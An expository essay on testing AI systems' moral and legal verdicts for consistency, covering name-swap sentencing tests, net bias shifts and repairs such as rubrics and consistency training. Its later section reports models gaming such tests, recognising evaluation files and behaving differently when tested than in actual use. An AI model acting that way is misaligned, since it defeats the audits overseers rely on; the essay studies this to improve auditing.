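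A tester can show that two prison sentences aren't both defensible by knowing only how wide the range of defensible sentences is. If lawyers agree that the range spans at most four years but dispute where it starts, sentences of 7 and 12 years can't both be defensible, while 10 and 12 may be. This method doesn't work for verdicts of "at fault" and "not at fault", because there is no distance between them to measure. If both verdicts are defensible, anyone who objects to a model switching between them needs a reason other than that one of them is indefensible.

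### If moral claims are true or false

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If Ann did wrong when she read Ben's messages, an answer that clears her is false, just as one of the chess engine's two evaluations is. So for a realist, the original argument holds wherever a moral claim is definitely true or false.

But a realist can accept that some cases have no definite answer. Marmor agrees with the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau that vague moral concepts don't imply that morality is a matter of opinion. A model that calls the teacher's exaggeration honest on one run and dishonest on the next may have made no error either time. This is a problem for testers, because verdicts flip most often in ambiguous cases, where a flip is the weakest evidence of an error. A model can also give inconsistent verdicts on a case that isn't morally ambiguous,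 so the inconsistency doesn't show that both verdicts are defensible.

Even when one of two verdicts must be false, more testing won't show which. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who believed in moral truth, held in *Justice for Hedgehogs* that only other moral convictions can support a moral conviction. On his view, a tester who finds that a system both blames and clears Ann has to argue about privacy and trust to work out which verdict is false.

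### If moral verdicts express attitudes

Expressivists think that calling stealing wrong expresses disapproval rather than reporting a fact. Constructivists think that people make moral truths, for example by reasoning in a certain way from commitments they already have. On either view, a flip can be a fault even if no independent fact makes one verdict false. A man who plans to spend Monday in Paris and also plans to spend it in Oslo has made no false statement, but he can't carry out both plans. Blaming Ann for an act and also clearing her of it is a similar failure.

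The identity swap is harder for an expressivist to explain because it involves two people. Wanting 14 months for Hansen and 20 for Demir is no more contradictory than liking one song and disliking another. The attitudes clash only if they are attitudes to kinds of conduct, regardless of the offender. Hare gets this condition from his requirement that moral judgments be universalizable, but someone who rejects that requirement could accept both prison terms without contradiction.

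It is also unclear whether a single agent holds the conflicting attitudes when the verdicts come from separate conversations with a language model. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that such models aren't integrated individuals. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel. Conflicting verdicts from two conversations may then be closer to a disagreement between two advisers than to a contradiction in one adviser's views.

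That defense covers only some flips. A model might reasonably give a devout user and a secular user different advice about the same marriage if each asked for it within their own moral outlook. But no moral outlook justifies a verdict that depends on which option comes first in the prompt. The defense also fails when one institution adopts both outputs. A court that signs Hansen's 14 months and Demir's 20 can't justify the difference by saying that the two drafts came from different conversations.

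### Worse treatment for no reason

Marmor's second robber can't complain that 12 years is too long, but he can complain that another man got 10 for the same crime. The complaint is comparative, so it would disappear if both men got 12. One might answer that he merely had bad luck. If the courts had drawn both sentences in a fair lottery, each man would have had the same chance of the shorter one.

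Judges reject this defense for their own rulings. Samaha (2009) reports in *Randomization in Adjudication* that American judges have punished colleagues for deciding disputes by coin toss. But most courts assign cases to judges at random, and because judges differ in competence and ideology, the assignment determines some outcomes. A defender of an erratic AI judge could therefore argue that defendants' outcomes already depend partly on chance.

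Samaha's defense of assignment lotteries doesn't apply well to prison sentences. He argues that excellent judges are scarce and that litigants can't each have a share of one, so an equal chance is a fair way to allocate them. Prison time, however, can be divided. If 10 and 12 years are equally suitable for two identical robberies, the system can give both robbers 11. Choosing at random between 10 and 12 creates an easily avoidable inequality. The lottery defense is stronger for bail, where a court can't half release someone, but only if release and detention are equally suitable.

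A lottery must at least give everyone the same chance. According to Samaha, apparently nobody asked a judge to condemn the United States' 1969 Vietnam draft lottery for being random, but someone did sue because it wasn't random enough. By that standard, random flips between Hansen and Demir are fair in one respect, but a net shift against Demir is not. Suppose Demir gets the longer sentence with probability 0.6 and Hansen with probability 0.5. Demir has a complaint even if every sentence is lawful, and even on a run where he gets the shorter one. His complaint assumes only that ethnicity must not affect a defendant's chances, so it doesn't depend on there being a single right sentence. The net shift therefore matters more than the flip rate when both verdicts are permissible.

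### Reasons that did not fix the verdict

Marmor observes that if reasons determine the decision in two similar cases, courts don't need a separate rule about treating like cases alike, because the reasons already lead to similar rulings. It follows that when the rulings differ, something other than the shared reasons must have contributed. Let $R(x)$ be the reasons that a system states in case $x$, and suppose that they alone fix its verdict, so that $f(x) = g(R(x))$ for some rule $g$. Then

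$$R(x) = R(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

Suppose the system sentences Hansen to 14 months and Demir to 20, and justifies both sentences by saying that the injury was serious, the attack was unprovoked and the defendant had one earlier conviction. Those three reasons alone didn't determine the sentences, because they are the same in both cases. The difference may come from the name or from random variation, and the tester can compare it with the noise floor to find out. Concluding that the stated reasons were not enough to determine the sentences doesn't require a theory of morality, because the conclusion is about how the system reached its output.

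The inference is weaker when the stated reasons also differ. If the system stresses the broken jaw in Demir's case and the single earlier conviction in Hansen's, each set of reasons might determine the sentence in its own case. The tester then has to explain why the same facts led to different reasons. This happened in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests on federal appeals, where the models weighed the same arguments differently from run to run.

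It isn't always a fault when the stated reasons for a verdict don't fully determine it. If any sentence from 12 to 24 months is defensible, something besides those reasons has to determine the number, and an honest judge can admit that. But suppose a system's draft ruling says that the severity of the injury requires 20 months, when the same system has just given 14 months for the same injury. If the severity alone didn't produce the 20 months, the draft misdescribes how the system reached that sentence, and even someone who thinks there is no correct sentence can object to the false explanation.

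### Checkerboard laws

Dworkin thought that consistency has a value of its own. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a law that forbids abortion for women born in even years and permits it for women born in odd years. People who consider a ban unjust should prefer this law to a total ban, and people who consider abortion a grave wrong should prefer it to permitting every abortion. Yet hardly anyone would accept it as a compromise. Dworkin inferred that besides results and fair compromise, people want the law to have what he called *integrity*, meaning that the state acts on a single coherent set of principles.

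Marmor (2004) answers in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* that a simpler objection to the law is that no good reason supports sorting women by when they were born. He contrasts the abortion law with a minimum voting age, where the exact cutoff is also arbitrary but there is a good reason to draw a line somewhere. Westmoreland also rejects the claim that only integrity can explain what is wrong with checkerboard laws.

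A tester can condemn a system that decides bail by year of birth without choosing between these explanations. But if Marmor is right, checkerboard laws are poor evidence that consistency matters for its own sake. Marmor also doubts that a state should pursue integrity at all, because reasonable citizens hold conflicting moral views and making the whole law coherent could impose one group's view on everyone. He thinks even one person's moral outlook is bound to be somewhat incoherent, except perhaps that of a strict utilitarian, who judges everything by its effect on total welfare.

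The principle that courts should treat like cases alike faces similar doubts. Strauss (2002) had already questioned it in *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* Marmor considers two arguments for it. The first is that uniform rulings reassure people that the judge isn't prejudiced. Marmor thinks published reasons and appeals do this better, since a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. The second is that uniformity makes the law predictable. That is useful for taxes, but Marmor sees no benefit in letting would-be robbers calculate their exact sentences. He also finds advantages in variation, because it lets courts try different solutions to a hard problem and serve communities with different needs.

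These doubts have less force when applied to AI systems. Published reasons are a weak safeguard if they may not be what produced the verdict. A tester can also give a system the same case twice and change only the name, so that no other difference between the cases can justify different verdicts, whereas a human judge never gets such a pair. Variation also lacks the advantages Marmor describes when it is random. He notes that experiments are pointless unless someone can observe their effects and learn from them. When a model gives Demir six extra months because of a random draw, the draw doesn't serve any community's needs, and nobody learns anything about sentencing from it.

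A tester who demands consistency across every pair of vaguely similar cases may also be demanding too much. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, derive Dworkin's integrity formally from the precept that like cases deserve like treatment. They conclude that the precept, which critics such as Westen had called empty, decides far more cases than its supporters would want, often in ways that most legal theorists would reject. The written list of relevant differences limits the demand for consistency.

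### The consistent bigot and the erratic judge

Three invented judges show why a tester can't rank systems by consistency alone. All three sentence people for assaults like Hansen's and Demir's, where the law allows 12 to 24 months. The consistent bigot always gives men with names like Hansen's 14 months and men with names like Demir's 20. The occasional bigot gives everyone 14 months, except in one kind of assault, where he gives men with names like Demir's 20. That kind makes up a tenth of the cases. The erratic judge tosses a coin for each person to choose between 14 and 20 months.

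| Judge | Flips when the same file returns | Flips when the name changes | Net shift against Demir | Hansen's average sentence | Demir's average sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent bigot | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 14 months | 20 months |
| Occasional bigot | 0% | 10% | 10 points | 14 months | 14.6 months |
| Erratic judge | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 17 months | 17 months |

If the tester only resubmits the same files, both bigots get perfect scores. If the tester also swaps names but reports only the flip rate, the occasional bigot still looks much better than the erratic judge. The tester can identify the prejudiced judges only by measuring the net shift.

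Demir would also do best under the occasional bigot, serving 14.6 months on average instead of 17. The erratic judge treats Demir as well as Hansen, but does not treat him well. Someone who cares most about equal chances will think the bigots are worse than the erratic judge. Someone who cares most about whether reasons govern the verdict will object to all three, because the erratic judge decides without any reason and the bigots use one that the law forbids.

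Consistency also doesn't show that a judge's principles are decent. Like the judge who always convicts, a consistent bigot could pass the name-swap test by treating everyone harshly. If he gave every defendant 20 months, and that were too long for this assault, he would remove the inequality by wronging Hansen too. Peters argues in *Foolish Consistency* that equality fails as a substantive norm in adjudication. At the least, one defendant's overlong sentence is a poor reason to give the next defendant the same.

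### Whether agreement makes truth likely

A system whose verdicts fit together over thousands of cases might still seem likely to be right about most of them. Some epistemologists have defended a similar idea about beliefs in general. In the 1980s, Laurence BonJour argued, in a theory he later gave up, that if a system of beliefs stays coherent for a long time while observation keeps adding to it, the best explanation is that the beliefs are largely true. He compared coherent beliefs to independent witnesses. If enough witnesses tell the same story, their agreement can make it credible, even if none of them would be credible alone.

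Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), replied that agreement can't create credibility from nothing. Suppose that one of ten suspects is guilty and that two witnesses each name a suspect at random. They both name the guilty person 1% of the time and agree on an innocent one 9% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right one time in ten, no more often than either witness alone. Now suppose that each witness is right 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. Both are right in 9% of cases and agree on the same innocent person in about 5.4%, so agreement raises the probability that they are right to

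$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.054} \approx 62\%.$$

A defender of BonJour could say that we often don't know how reliable the witnesses are, and that their agreement is evidence that they are reliable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that both always tell the truth and an 80% chance that both guess. If they agree, there is about a 74% chance that they are right. But each witness alone already had a 28% chance of being right, compared with 10% from guessing, so the agreement amplified credibility that was already there. Olsson also proved that, even with independent and somewhat reliable witnesses, no measure of coherence guarantees that more coherent reports are more likely to be true.

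Verdicts from one AI system aren't even independent, since they come from the same training. If a model has a 70% chance of identifying who was at fault, and retelling the story just triggers the same answer, the chance that it is right is still 70%. In chess, consistency does increase with skill. When Fluri and colleagues let the engine examine eight times as many positions, it became stronger and its inconsistencies fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But chess players know independently, from the results of games, that a longer search makes the engine stronger. There are no such results to confirm that models with more consistent moral verdicts judge better.

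The tests also don't establish coherence in the philosophers' sense, which requires beliefs to support one another as well as avoid contradiction. Marmor notes that beliefs can be consistent but unrelated, like the beliefs that John is a law professor, that two and two make four, and that all swans are white. Similarly, a system could pass all of these tests without having any principle that connects its view of burglary with its view of broken promises.

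### Performance and competence

Such a system may lack moral competence, as Haas and colleagues use the term in a 2026 *Nature* paper. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, they distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that existing tests don't establish competence, partly because models' training texts already include the standard moral dilemmas and people's comments on them. Joshua May, a philosopher and coauthor, doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

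To test for competence, the researchers propose using unfamiliar scenarios, so that a model can't easily pass by guessing the expected answer, and varying both relevant and irrelevant details within each one. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party. A competent model's verdict should therefore depend on whether the lie is for a surprise party, but not on the day of the week. This combines required-change and no-change relations, and passing both on new cases is some evidence that the relevant facts drive a model's verdicts.

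Failing such a test tells us more than passing it. Wasson and colleagues treat a ranking as necessary for weighing one moral value against another, but not as proof of it. They also note that people reverse moral choices when the framing or order changes, so if one reversal disproved moral competence, few people would have it. It makes more sense to treat competence as a matter of degree and ask how reliably the verdict changes in response to the relevant facts and only those facts. Wasson and colleagues' requirement also assumes that the verdicts should form a single ranking or a mixture of rankings, which is false when sound rules create a cycle.

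Snoswell and colleagues propose moving from verdicts to reasons. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral abilities of language models:

| What the papers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 (75%) |
| Asked the model for justifications | 33 (48%) |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 (41%) |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 (39%) |
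| Checked whether verdicts fell within reasonable bounds | 10 (15%) |
| Checked whether the justifications actually produced the verdicts | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues think reference answers are usually unavailable in ethics because reasonable people disagree. They suggest asking instead whether the model behaves like a reasonable person, who reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, judges morally similar situations consistently, and makes understandable mistakes. Consistency matters on this account because it lets other people predict how someone will respond to reasons and cooperate with that person, which doesn't require a single right answer. The standard still has to include the acceptable range, because a consistent bigot is also predictable.

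The proposal still needs an answer key, but the key is easier to write. People who disagree about whether Ann or Ben was more at fault can still agree that neither deserved a beating, so they can exclude some verdicts without choosing among the rest. The researchers also want to break moral reasoning into steps and compare the model's work on each step with human experts' work. But experts can disagree about reasons as well as verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues accept this and recommend testing reasoning under several moral theories, since they see no definitive way to choose among them.

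The most promising part of the proposal for consistency tests is checking whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, because this requires no agreement about ethics. The tester can remove the fact that the model calls decisive and run the case again, as with the grounds of a cycle. One unchanged verdict isn't conclusive, since the same conduct might be wrong for another reason. But if the verdict stays the same whenever the tester removes a supposedly decisive fact, the stated reasons probably didn't produce it.

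Test files may also make the task too easy by presenting the relevant facts in a neat summary. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in their survey that made a model pick out the moral issue from a raw stream of information. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, reports that several models did worse than people at recognizing what mattered morally when new scenarios mixed it with irrelevant details. A system can be consistent about facts that someone has highlighted and still miss the same facts in a long court record. In the burglary test, the tester could mention Daniel's honest belief that Carl lived in the house on page 40 of a police interview and nowhere else, and see whether the system still acquits him.

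## Repairing an inconsistent judge

A developer whose system fails these tests can change how people query it, add instructions to the prompt, use a fixed rule for the final decision, or retrain the model. Each of these changes can lower a flip rate without improving the verdicts.

### Asking more than once

The least intrusive repair changes neither the model nor the case file. The court asks about each case twice, listing the possible verdicts in one order and then in the other, and averages the two probabilities for each verdict. Reversing the order only swaps the two terms of the average, so it can't affect the result.

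This works for any edit that undoes itself. If $s$ exchanges the names Hansen and Demir, the average

$$\bar f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) + f(s(x))\big]$$

is the same for $x$ and $s(x)$. A system that gives Hansen 14 months and Demir 20 would then give both 17. The cost is twice as many runs, and it doubles with every further attribute, so ten attributes with two values each would take 1,024 runs per case.

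Averaging can also hide an unstable judge, as it hid contradictory rankings in the chained tests. Suppose two systems have these probabilities of choosing prison for the same defendant:

| System | Prison listed first | Prison listed last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Unstable | 95% | 25% | 60% |

The two systems have the same average, although the second system's verdict depends mainly on the layout of the prompt. The court should therefore record the gap between the two orders as well as the average. It could also accept a verdict only when one run in each order gives the same answer, and send the rest to a human. The human would then decide 48% of such cases with the steady system and about 73% with the unstable one.

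Xu and colleagues ran every comparison of two chatbots twice in each order, which takes four calls. For stronger judge models, using both orders countered position bias better than picking one order at random, with reductions of 17% to 44%. But cycles on individual instructions remained, so removing the effect of order doesn't make a judge consistent in other respects.

Courts can reduce random variation by taking the majority verdict of several runs, but this can make a bias worse. Suppose the system chooses between 14 and 20 months, and picks 20 in 60% of runs when the defendant is Demir and 40% when he is Hansen. With the majority of nine runs, Demir gets 20 months 73% of the time and Hansen 27%, so the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 47. Averaging the nine sentences would avoid this and leave the expected gap at 1.2 months, but a court can't average "guilty" and "not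 guilty".

### Prompting for consistency

A developer can also instruct the model to check its own answers. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, so they told the model to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. They then repeated three tests. The first checked whether the two probabilities added up to 1, the second whether reworded questions got the same forecast, and the third whether the forecasts followed Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other. The table shows how often the forecasts broke the required relation by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

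| Test | Number of items | Original prompt | Prompt about opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions | 175 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded questions | 104 | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction reduced violations on opposite questions from 19 to 5. The other two tests had five more violations each, which could be chance. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the same prompt raised the violation rate for rewording from 30.8% to 41.3% but lowered it for Bayes' rule from 68.6% to 51.0%. The gain therefore didn't carry over reliably, but these results don't show that improving one kind of consistency worsens another.

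A second instruction told the models to restate each question in a standard form before answering. It was meant to reduce violations on reworded questions, but even those rose slightly in both models, partly because the models didn't always arrive at the same standard form. These models are obsolete, but instructions can still backfire. In Lee and colleagues' dilemmas about acting and doing nothing, asking models to imagine the reversed situation increased omission bias. After changing a prompt, a developer should rerun every test, not just the one that prompted the change.

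### Letting a rubric decide

A more intrusive repair takes the decision away from the model. In the version Basu and Chakraborty tested, the model reads the case and fills in a short form, which an ordinary program scores with a fixed rubric. For loans, the rubric gives two points for good credit, one for stable employment and one for low debt relative to income. The program approves anyone with at least two points. The form has no field for the applicant's name, so the name can affect the decision only if it changes how the model fills in the other fields.

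| Model | Flip rate when the model decides | Flip rate with the rubric | 95% interval with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% | 0.0–1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.7–3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% | 1.8–3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 2.0–3.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.7–3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% | 3.2–5.2% |
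| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.5–3.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% | 5.1–7.5% |

The median reduction was 49%. Kimi's improvement is too large to be chance, but its original rate was close to the study's noise floor of about 5%, so the rubric may have removed mostly random flips rather than prejudice.

Basu and Chakraborty think GPT-5.2 got worse because it filled in the form inconsistently. Under the loan rubric, for example, an applicant with fair credit, a stable job and low debt scores exactly the two points needed for approval. If the model records each of the two facts that earn those points correctly in 90% of runs, independently of the other, the rubric approves the loan in 81% of runs. Two runs on the same file then disagree about 31% of the time. A model that decided directly might weigh the whole file and approve the loan in 95% of runs, and then two runs would disagree less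 than 10% of the time. But the increase for GPT-5.2 may not be real. The original rate comes from only 300 pairs, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve.

The rubric's effect also depended on the field. In hiring, swapping the prestige of a source flipped 10.9% of decisions without a rubric and none with one. In education, prestige swaps flipped 0.9% of decisions without a rubric and 12.2% with one, while the flip rate for framing swaps rose from 0.0% to 16.3%. The two sets of figures cover slightly different groups of models, but that can't explain such large increases. Basu and Chakraborty recommend rubrics for fields with objective criteria.

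Even a perfectly consistent rubric can't account for facts its author left out. The loan form records the purpose of the loan, but the rubric doesn't use it, and "fair" and "poor" credit both get zero points. For the burglary in the sample specification, a form might include the value of the jewelry, earlier convictions and each man's role. Daniel honestly believed that Carl lived in the house, and without a field for that belief, the rubric would produce a conviction every time. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that rubrics can't handle cases outside their rules. One partial remedy is to add a field for facts the form doesn't cover and have a human decide any case where the model fills it in. This brings back the model's discretion, because the model has to identify which facts might matter.

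### Training the model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* changes the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to stop models from adopting a user's wrong answer. They took a multiple-choice question $x$ and made a second version $x'$ in which the user says they prefer an incorrect option. The model answered the plain question, and the researchers then trained it to give the same answer $y$ to the second version, by minimizing

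$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x').$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x')$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to $x'$. The loss falls as that probability rises, and nobody has to supply a correct answer. The training made Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, without lowering their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tested a newer variant of the method, also using MMLU questions with an added user preference.

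Irpan and colleagues point out that the method strengthens good behavior the model already has but doesn't teach it any that is new. With factual questions, the developer can check that the model's answer to the plain version is usually right. In a name swap, neither file is the plain version. Using Hansen's file as the reference teaches the model to give Demir 14 months, and using Demir's teaches it to give Hansen 20. The developer could avoid favoring either man by using a file without a name, but the model's sentence for that file may also be too long.

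Consistency training can also strengthen bad behavior. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models that had each been trained to misbehave in a particular way. Some models gamed the scoring of their tasks, and two of the methods reduced this in 80% of runs. Others agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse. The seven methods include the one that Irpan and colleagues had used successfully, though on different models. These percentages count runs and don't measure how much the behavior changed.

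Africa and Mani argue that pressure to agree suppresses behavior that varies from prompt to prompt and reinforces behavior that is already stable. In sentencing, training for agreement between repeated runs could make the erratic judge steadier, but it would leave the consistently bigoted one unchanged. They recommend careful audits before anyone uses such training in critical systems.

### Passing the test without judging better

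A developer who trains a model on name swaps rewards it for giving the same verdict under both names, which it can do in several ways. Suppose the original model gave Hansen 14 months and Demir 20, and that 14 is the better sentence.

| What the model learns | Hansen | Demir | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better sentence for both | 14 months | 14 months | No fault to find |
| The worse sentence for both | 20 months | 20 months | A rise in the average sentence |
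| Refusal | No sentence | No sentence | A count of refusals |
| Recognition of test files | 14 months in tests and in court | 14 months in tests, 20 in court | Swaps made in files from actual use |

A flip rate alone can't distinguish these models from one another. Training on required changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models that Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of Chinese criminal cases probably just learned to recognize how the researchers wrote them.

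Recognition is becoming a serious concern because current models often notice that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in an OpenAI safety test with their behavior in similar situations in actual use. The test measured whether AI agents respect warnings they come across during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in actual use. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports more generally, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

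Noticing a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in actual use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The purpose of a name-swap test may be easy to guess because the files often use names chosen to signal ethnicity.

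Newer models may react to slighter hints that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor's share fell only from 57% to 53%. None of these experiments involved moral or legal verdicts, so they show that a model's recognition of a test could distort a swap test, but not that it has.

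OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. For legal verdicts, a tester can take files that the system has already judged in actual use, change only the name, and resubmit them through the same channel as ordinary work. Resubmitting some files unchanged gives the noise floor. The tester can also keep a whole type of edit out of the training data. If a developer trained the model on name swaps, the tester would swap neighborhoods or dialects to see whether the improvement carries over.

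### What an audit report should record

An audit report should let readers tell whether a judge has been repaired or has only learned to pass the tests. The entries below describe an invented audit of a retrained sentencing system.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Model version, full prompt, temperature, length limit, the court's own app, March 3–7 |
| Test relation and its basis | Same sentence when only the name changes, because the statute excludes ethnicity |
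| Cases | 600 assault files from actual use, 150 of them borderline |
| Noise floor | 4% for unchanged files |
| Flips by direction | 30 against Demir, 12 against Hansen |
| Net shift | 3 points against Demir (95% interval 0.9 to 5.1) |
| Required changes | Correct new verdict in 88 of 100 pairs |
| Refusals | 9 further files, listed separately and not counted as passes |
| Average sentence | 16.1 months before retraining, 18.4 after |
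| Repairs in use | Both orders averaged, with a 12-point gap between them |
| Training data | Included name swaps, but no swaps of neighborhood |
| Signs of recognition | Reasoning mentions a test in 3% of runs |

In this example, the net shift shows that retraining didn't remove the bias, and the average sentence shows that the system also became harsher. The tester should run the same files before and after retraining, since otherwise the longer sentences could come from more serious assaults in the second set. The report should also give separate results for borderline files and results with each repair turned off, because a system that averages the verdicts from both orders will pass an order test even if the order affects the model's verdicts.

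Settings can affect the verdicts. Basu and Chakraborty list the provider, temperature and maximum answer length for every model, along with the dates of their experiments. The maximum ranged from 500 to 4,096 tokens, and a low limit can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches a decision. If the vendor replaces the model or changes the prompt, the tester has to measure everything again, including the noise floor.
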